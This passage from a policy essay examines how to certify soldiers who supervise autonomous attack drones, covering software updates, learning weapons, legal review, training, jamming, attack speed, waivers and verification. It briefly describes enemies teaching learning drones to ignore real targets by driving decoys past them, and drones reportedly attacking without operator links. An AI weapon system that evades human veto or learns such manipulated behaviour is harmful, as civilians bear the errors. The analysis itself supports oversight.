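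During the changeover, all four drones in a crew's care should run the same version, because operators could easily forget which ones have trouble at dusk if the versions were mixed. The squadron could switch one crew at a time, as its operators pass. Until then, however, the crew would be using the old version, which makes three times as many errors by day.

### Time, place, deception and incidents

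A certificate can go out of date even if the software stays the same. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that has been through the senior review already needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An operator's certificate needs similar triggers, plus two that concern the operator's own performance.

*Elapsed time* affects each operator separately, so each operator's certificate needs an expiry date and a rule requiring recent practice, as it would for aircrew. Passing the dusk test should not extend the expiry date, because an hour of judging dusk notices gives the operator no practice with lost links or handovers.

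A *new region or target type* affects every operator sent to that region or assigned that target. If the squadron moves to a country where farmers use old army lorries, the testers should first check whether the drones can tell those lorries from military ones. If the drones can, the operators might need only a short test with local vehicles. If the mission changes from vehicles to boats, the operators should requalify for boats, even if the software has handled them for years.

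*Enemy deception* is harder to notice than a software update, which has a release date and version number. The enemy might disguise farm lorries with pipes so that the drones waste their weapons and kill civilians. Intelligence staff would probably see this first, so they need the authority to trigger a review. The service could restrict attacks on lorries the same day, brief the operators, and add the disguise to the test scenes. The operators' certificates would remain valid for other vehicles.

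After an incident, the commander must decide whom to suspend before anyone knows the cause. She could take the operator off attack missions for a few days while investigators show other crews the notice the operator saw. If most of those crews also let the attack proceed, the service should restrict the software for every squadron that uses it. If most crews stop the attack, the operator needs a retest on that kind of case.

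### Weapons that keep learning

A drone that learns during its missions has no fixed version for an examiner to test. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* contrasts static systems, which learn from fixed training data, with continual learning systems, which keep changing after deployment. Testers can look for a static system's weaknesses in advance, but their results for a continual learning system may stop being true once it meets new conditions.

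This problem will probably arise mostly in the future. The article describes two cases from Ukraine in June and July 2026 in which drones reportedly attacked without a link to an operator, but notes that neither involved a system adapting to battlefield data. The Department of Defense manual doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for it are not mature. The manual may therefore not cover some of the agents that Search wants pilots to direct.

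A drone can learn without immediately changing its behaviour. Camacho (2026), in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, describes an arrangement in which one model controls the machine while a second learns beside it and replaces it only after meeting set criteria. Camacho works for a company that sells software-testing tools, so he has an interest in more testing. But the arrangement would help an examiner, because she could identify the one model in control at any moment and copy it into a simulator.

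Locking the software during a mission would keep the drones from changing during a watch, but that would not be enough for a certificate if they changed every night. If each of four drones learned from its own flights, they could also come to behave differently, and the crew would have to remember the weaknesses of each.

An enemy could also exploit the learning between missions by driving decoys past the drones for weeks, which might teach them to ignore real launchers. The fixed scenes wouldn't reveal this unless one of them showed a similar launcher. A lock also can't keep the surroundings from changing. Camacho warns that a system may behave dangerously even when every component works as intended, because real conditions differ from those in development.

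The safest arrangement is to collect what the drones learn, train one new version from it, and apply the renewal rule to that version. A learning weapon is then treated as an ordinary weapon with frequent updates. The drones would adapt more slowly, which could be serious if the enemy changed its jamming during a mission.

If a service lets the drones learn during missions anyway, the certificate could cover at most the parts that learning can't alter. Camacho calls for *guardrails*, fixed checks that keep an AI's output within authorised limits. These could keep a drone inside the search area and enforce its time limit, but they can't define every difference between a farm lorry and a rocket launcher. The operator's ability to notice when a drone confuses the two would depend on software that no examiner had tested her with.

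### Repeating the legal review

Military lawyers also have to decide when an update has turned an approved weapon into a different one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to review new weapons. An article in the politics blog Duck of Minerva observes that this process assumes a weapon takes years to develop, which leaves time for a review. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but a Pentagon directive cited in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons.

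The word "modified", read literally, could cover every software release. Hegseth's counter-drone memo is narrower and allows a repeat safety review only after a material change that creates new risk. The dusk update would count as a material change on any sensible reading, but the service would know this only after comparing where the errors occur. If it looked only at overall accuracy, it might conclude that the risk had gone down.

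Wood and Hamilton point out that the legal review, the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and the testing all draw on the same evidence, and that testing can take longer than the manufacturer needs to produce the next version. If review starts only when a version of the weapon is ready to field, a defect may force engineers to redo every later version they have built on that version.

Wood and Hamilton would therefore place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where they could review software continuously while engineers are still developing it. The companies would decide when to ask for advice, which makes the idea easy for them to accept but also lets them avoid awkward questions. Continuous review would also need to give operators a definite answer about which version they may use at any given time and under what restrictions.

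The same evidence could support the operator's renewal. If the lawyers approve the July update on condition that nobody uses it at dusk, that restriction has to appear on the sergeant's certificate and in the commander's orders. If the lawyers approved the drones partly because trained operators catch most wrong attacks, an update that makes those attacks harder to catch also weakens the legal approval.

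Testers may struggle to keep up with AI updates. In the slide deck *Test Design Policies and Practices*, Beyrodt (2023), a test design director, called continuous operational testing of systems with AI "not executable" and left checks on updated AI to later rounds of testing. The Department of Defense manual, issued 16 months later, nevertheless requires testing to keep pace with the model's development. An automated comparison of two versions is easier than a full field test, so the renewal rule may be practical even if Beyrodt is right.

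An article from AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics, argues that dropping a testing requirement for machine learning would be unlikely to do much harm, partly because a human must still order any attack. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human order for each attack, and a person is a weaker safeguard if nobody has tested where the new version fails. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the opposite concern in a June letter to Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if its rewritten directive shortened testing or made it harder for operators to exercise judgement.

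### The records behind a suspension

To suspend a certificate fairly, a commander needs to know which machine the operator was supervising, what it showed her and what she did. The ground station should record the software version on each drone, the names of the crew, the picture behind each notice, and the exact times of each notice and any stop command. It should also record the light and weather, any change to the search area or the orders, and whether the operator opened each picture.

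The drones' own records matter too. Camacho lists the events that monitoring software should capture, including unfamiliar inputs, low confidence and the activation of a guardrail. If a drone attacked a farm lorry after recording that the picture was unlike anything in its training, but the screen didn't show this to the operator, the service should examine the screen before suspending her.

The Pentagon has begun to require part of this record-keeping. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. These records would help investigators trace how a version was produced. Investigators would still need a separate record of which version was on the drone at the time of an incident,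 and whether the operator had passed a test on it.

A version mismatch is the easiest case to decide. If the sergeant has passed only on the old version of the software and the drones now run the new one, her certificate shouldn't cover attacks at dusk, however good her record is. A computer could compare the versions when she logs in.

It is harder to tell whether her performance has slipped. She may have stopped few attacks because the drones were right, so reviewers would have to examine a sample of past notices, including ones she let through without trouble. Suppose they find that she opened the picture for nine in ten dusk notices before the update but only four in ten afterwards. Even if she has not yet let a wrong attack through, the commander would have good reason to suspend her permission to supervise attacks at dusk until she passes a retest.

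## Mass fielding, combat speed and enforcement

A commander can suspend an operator only if someone else can take her watch, and in a large war her squadron may have nobody to spare. Drones may also attack too quickly for any operator to stop them, and perhaps no one outside the squadron will ever check who was at the console. Any of these problems could make certification ineffective in war, even if it works well in peacetime.

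### What the drone courses certify

A US Air Force fighter pilot trains for roughly two years before joining a combat squadron, and the service has long struggled to reach its target of about 1,500 new pilots a year. Drone operators need far less time. The Army's new 15X specialists, who fly and repair drones of all sizes, take a 15-week course after basic training. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army’s new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* that more than 250 had graduated by late August and that the commander in charge expected 770 by the end of the year. The Army wants 2,000 to 3,000, and the commander had enough recruits but too few barracks beds.

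The Marine Corps trains people faster. The 1st Marine Division's Attack Drone Operators Course takes 15 training days. The leaders who plan how a unit will use the drones get two days, according to DroneXL's *Marine Corps drone training unveiled* (2026), and that is very little if their plan is the main safeguard.

The Marine Corps' attack drones arrived before most of their operators were certified. The Corps' *Guidance for the Fielding of the Neros Archer* scheduled the first deliveries of that drone for September 2025, with short-term training until a permanent solution was ready. In October 2025, the Corps had no first-person-view drones (which a pilot steers through a video feed from the drone's camera) in service. *Marine Corps fields 3,500 first-person view attack drones* (Ceder, 2026) reports that it had fielded that number by May 2026. Seapower's *Marine Corps Launches New Drone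 Training Program* reports that early certifications covered 19 attack drone operators through two competitions and 14 more in one expeditionary unit, with hundreds to follow.

These certificates mostly cover flying a drone and attacking with it. The Marine course certifies graduates in piloting, carrying out missions and working with drones in unit training. A Marine who steers a drone into a vehicle has chosen that vehicle himself, so he isn't supervising an autonomous weapon. None of the courses appears to test whether a student would stop a machine that had chosen the wrong vehicle. Students also get little practice at attacking. An advanced Army course recently raised its live engagements from five to 12, according to DVIDS's *Fort Rucker's Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course Ramps Up Tactical Drone Training*.

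A two-week course for military police is the closest match to a pilot's qualification on one type of aircraft. EIN Presswire's *USAMPS tailors new advanced UAS operator training to meet MP-specific warfighting demands* says the course certifies soldiers on two drones, one of which uses AI to navigate buildings. The 15X course can't easily do the same. Its commander told Nieberg that he has the equivalent of "30 weapons" to teach, and his instructors want graduates who can learn a new drone in hours. A separate certificate for every model would be unworkable there, but one tied to shared control software might be manageable.

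### Losses in Ukraine

Ukrainian schools generally train new attack drone pilots in weeks, but units can lose them faster than that. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes a brigade that reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in one week, after Russia's elite drone unit began targeting them. Ukrainian frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should have.

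Such losses can leave a unit short of certified operators. Suppose a unit has ten operators, loses one a week, and starts training each replacement only after the loss. If training and testing take three weeks, an average of three posts will lack a certified operator. At two losses a week, the average will be six. With a 15-week course, even one loss a week would eventually leave nobody certified.

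The examination causes little of this delay. A test with 29 seeded errors takes just under ten hours, so dropping it would save a day or two of the three weeks. A reserve of operators who had already passed would help much more, though a country as short of soldiers as Ukraine may not be able to keep one.

Testing specialists in peacetime looks manageable. Testing 3,000 operators for ten hours each takes 30,000 simulator hours, which 15 simulators could provide in a year if each ran for 2,000 hours. Testing 100,000 operators in a year would take 500 simulators, plus examiners to staff them. The Pentagon plans to buy hundreds of thousands of attack drones, according to Jamison (2026), in *Marine Corps Unveils Drone Training Initiative*, but a service would need to give this examination only to operators who supervise drones that choose their own targets.

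### The guardsman and the Black Hawk

In August 2025, a National Guard sergeant with no aviation background learned to direct an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter in less than an hour (Fletcher, 2025, *Guardsman learns to fly autonomous Black Hawk in less than an hour*). He used a tablet to plan the helicopter's tasks during an exercise in Michigan, and it carried a 2,900-pound water tank slung underneath. Later, from a Coast Guard vessel more than 70 nautical miles away, he had it unload cargo and drop airborne troops.

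The story comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2025), which presents the sergeant as the first soldier to plan and command such missions independently. Murray adds in *Regular soldier flies remote-control Black Hawk chopper* that a standby pilot was on board for safety.

The demonstration does show that software can take over most of the flying, so a service could stop testing many of the manual skills that take pilots so long to learn. Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (2025) reports that the Army is looking for similar software that lets drones take orders instead of needing someone to fly them.

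The sergeant's example shows much less about whether an operator is ready to supervise a weapon. The reported tasks were transport and a simulated medical evacuation, and the published accounts don't describe a fault that the sergeant had to notice. If one had occurred, the standby pilot could have dealt with it. A drone operator might likewise learn to use her screen in an hour, but an examiner would still need about ten hours to find out how many of the drones' mistakes she catches.

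Three Army officers argue in the Modern War Institute's *Want to maximize drone integration in close combat* that AI makes the operator's job harder. In their example, a drone flags three possible enemy positions as a platoon begins an assault, rates one high-confidence and proposes a strike within seconds. The operator must work out whether that rating reflects a real enemy or a sensor fault, and where the friendly troops are, and a simple tablet doesn't help with either question.

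### Time to proficiency and a career field

In a War on the Rocks article, a Leonardo DRS executive with a commercial stake in the matter argues that time to proficiency should become a formal requirement. He sets a demanding standard for it. The time runs from when a representative operator first touches the system until she can recognise a problem, choose a sound response, recover from an error and explain her decision, all without a trainer prompting her, even if she completes a course sooner.

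He cites evidence that training lags behind equipment. A 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Army had fielded all six of its recent priority equipment efforts before finishing at least one required piece of planning, such as training.

He also concedes that companies could cheat by drilling the test soldiers until they score well. He proposes that the government choose the soldiers and limit the company's access to them. The requirement should also specify how many operators must become proficient. If half are ready in four days and the rest need a month, the median training time looks excellent even though half the squadron still can't do the job. A service could instead count the days until nine in ten pass.

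The executive wants soldiers ready within days. Major Lucas Ziller, an infantry officer, argues in a Modern War Institute article that short courses can't produce the people the Army needs. He helped integrate AI-enabled drones into a battalion's operations during a deployment to the Middle East. At one launch site, one processor could take in up to twenty sensor feeds at once, and a whole brigade could face hundreds. Soldiers spent less effort on flying and more on checking what the software had detected.

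Ziller wants the Army to create a job specialty for this work, with its own selection, promotion and continuing education. Many soldiers now do it on top of another job. *Drones up* (Bedwell, 2026) describes a ten-day National Guard course in Pennsylvania that accepts soldiers from any specialty, since any of them might have to operate a drone.

The Army has begun to move in Ziller's direction. Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) reports that the first ten warrant officers have qualified as robotics technicians after a 19-week course and will advise commanders on using autonomous systems. A career field would make certification easier because operators would stay in the job long enough to stay current, and some would become examiners.

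Part of Ziller's plan would make certification harder, however. He expects soldiers at the front to update target-recognition models themselves as conditions change, so each unit could end up with drones that no tester had compared with the version its operators trained on. The Army would have to choose between allowing these updates and tying certificates to a version, or limit soldiers to updates that testers had already checked.

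### Attacks too fast to stop

Critics of certification can still object that a well-trained operator may have no real control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that she doubted whether a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. Her testimony also covered software that only recommends targets, so the problem extends beyond autonomous weapons.

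*Hands on the Trigger*, a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. It argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven. These figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who don't have to distinguish weapons from ordinary vehicles. The report also argues that manual control means little in practice when operators have ten seconds or less, as in the 2003 Patriot shootings, which implies that its own five-second minimum is too short.

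Such a law would also have to specify when the five seconds end. If they end at impact and a drone needs three seconds to break off an attack, the operator has two seconds to decide. The proposal exempts defensive weapons that can't wait, which include many of the weapons people supervise today.

An examiner could measure the effect of speed by showing each candidate similar notices with 20, 10 and 5 seconds of warning. If a candidate catches 80 percent of the errors with 20 seconds and 15 percent with 5, her certificate should state a minimum warning time. If no candidate does better than chance at the weapon's real speed, the service should stop describing the weapon as supervised.

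Volume is a separate problem from speed. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and asks when human checking stops being meaningful. Spending a minute on each would take 200 hours, or a normal week for five people, so the average load alone doesn't rule out meaningful checks. But targets come in bursts, tired analysts slow down, and a minute may not be enough to learn whether anyone lives in the building next door.

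Jamming is harder to deal with, since an operator can't stop a drone she can't reach. Michael Carey, who leads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that approving each attack requires a working link, time to decide and enough attention, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. In his view, an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds is presenting the machine's judgement as a human decision.

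His argument is strongest for drones that search for their own targets. Many drones in Ukraine instead lock on to a target that a person has chosen and fly the last few hundred metres on their own if jamming cuts the link. That person has made the main decision, and an examiner can test how well she makes it. As Carey acknowledges, some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that an enemy can't jam.

### Moving the certificate to earlier decisions

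If nobody can stop the attack, a service can certify the people who decide where, when and against what the weapon may operate. Carey's proposal suits this well. Commanders would divide the battlefield into map cells and give each cell a risk level and a time limit. Each weapon would have a certified rating, and the cell would determine how much that weapon could do on its own. A weapon might attack freely in an empty field until noon but need a person's approval near a hospital.

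The weapon would carry the map and a clock, so the limits would hold without a radio link. When the time ran out, it would switch to its most restrictive mode. Navigation without satellites drifts, so the weapon could not operate autonomously in any cell where its position was too uncertain. If a drone could be 500 metres off course by the end of its flight, planners would have to keep it at least that far from the clinic.

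Carey certifies the machines but leaves open how to certify the officers who draw the cells. An examiner could give an officer the intelligence from a past campaign, ask her to classify the cells, and compare her answers with where civilians were. The examiner would need to check her time limits as carefully as her boundaries. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a cell at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives is about 5 percent in half an hour and 45 percent in six hours, so an officer who correctly judged the cell to be empty could still endanger civilians by setting too long a limit.

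How far this answers the objection depends on the weapon:

| Weapon and setting | Can an operator stop a wrong attack? | Whom to certify |
|---|---|---|
| Gun or interceptor defending a ship or base | Often not, because she has only seconds | Whoever chooses its mode, sector and hours, and the operators who can switch it off |
| Radar-hunting drone over a mapped area | Usually not after launch | The planners and the commander |
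| Drones hunting vehicles in an empty cell for a short time | Only while the link works | The planners and the commander, plus the operators if the service relies on their veto |
| Drones hunting vehicles near a town for hours | Yes, if she has enough warning and a link | Everyone involved, with no new attacks once the link fails |

The argument is strongest for weapons like Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Its targets have no one on board, and people can die if it acts too late. The main danger is that it hits a friendly or civilian aircraft. Planners can reduce that risk by choosing where and when to switch it on.

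Planning before launch works worst for the crew with the four drones, because their commander can't know in advance which farm lorries will drive past three hours later. So no plan can replace the operators' veto. Directive 3000.09 already requires that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not pick new targets when they lose contact. A service could apply the same rule to these four drones, but an enemy could then disable them with a jammer, and commanders under pressure would want to switch the rule off.

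### Who would examine

The Marine Corps' drone schools show how the conflict of interest could arise. TECOM, the Corps' training command, authorised seven organisations to run the first courses, including the 1st and 2nd Marine Divisions. A division that needs operators therefore also runs a school that certifies them. In 2026 a new central body, the Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group, took over writing the curriculum and certification standards, while regional hubs do the teaching, according to DVIDS's *TECOM establishes Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group and Counter Drone Team*.

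Central standards help, but a friendly examiner can still apply them leniently. Air Force examiners depend to some extent on their own commanders, though outside examiners can visit. A drone service could have examiners from one division test operators from another, and have the simulator record the scores so that nobody could inflate them.

It could also retest a random sample. Suppose outside examiners retest 20 operators whom a division has passed. If one good operator in ten fails a retest through bad luck, about two of the 20 should fail. Six or more failures would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so that result would justify having outsiders run the division's tests.

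### Waivers in wartime

No armed force would accept a rule that kept it from using its weapons during an attack if its certified operators were dead, so waivers are unavoidable. Forces already make exceptions in peacetime. TECOM, for example, lets Marines with earlier qualifications obtain certificates through a policy exception called "grandfathering". This is reasonable if someone checks their skills first, because even an experienced pilot may never have practised stopping an autonomous weapon.

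*Hands on the Trigger* would let commanders waive its five-second rule if they notified Congress. Notification is a useful deterrent when waivers are rare. But in the unit that loses two operators a week, six of the ten posts would need a waiver at any time, and Congress would soon receive too many notices to read.

A better waiver would restrict the weapon. If an uncertified soldier takes the watch, the drones could switch to a mode in which she must choose each target before they attack. The squadron would attack more slowly and could do little under jamming, so its commander would have a reason to get her tested soon. She might still choose badly, but a lapse of attention would no longer let a wrong attack through. A gun that protects a ship from missiles can't wait for an operator to choose each target, so its waiver could leave it in automatic mode but narrow the sector it covers.

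Every waiver should name the soldier, the test she has not passed and an expiry date, perhaps 30 days away. The commander who signed it should need a superior's approval to renew it. Someone also has to keep a list of operators and their waivers. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition* that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, plans a standing registry of drone operators from all the services. The unit is recruiting about 100 pilots for a competition between manufacturers, so the registry isn't a licensing system, but a licensing system would need the same kind of list, with test results, software versions and waivers added.

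### What another state could verify

Another government could verify that a certification system exists much more easily than it could verify the system's use in battle. One model is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how countries license civil pilots by studying national laws, staffing and records instead of retesting the pilots. The agency's founding treaty does not cover military aircraft, and armed forces would resist similar audit visits.

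States would have a good reason to resist letting foreign observers watch their examinations, because the best examination scenes show exactly what makes the drones fail, and an enemy could use them to design decoys. A state might let observers watch an examination that used invented scenes, but they would learn little about the real pass mark. Allies could go further, since many already certify the controllers who direct air attacks under a shared standard.

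During a war, outsiders would have almost no way to tell whether the person at a console held a certificate. They couldn't see her, and from the ground an attack she had checked carefully would look the same as one she had ignored. Software makes verification even harder, because a state could show inspectors drones that give the operator time to veto an attack, then change the setting the next day.

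Checks after an incident are more realistic. Each month, a state could give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of its register of operators, which is a short code computed from the files. The code reveals nothing about their contents but no longer matches if anyone alters them. If a drone later attacked a farm lorry, the state could open the sergeant's record to investigators, who would check it against the code. If it matched, they could be confident that nobody had invented her certificate after the attack. They would still have to rely on the state's word that her examiner was honest and that she was the person on watch.
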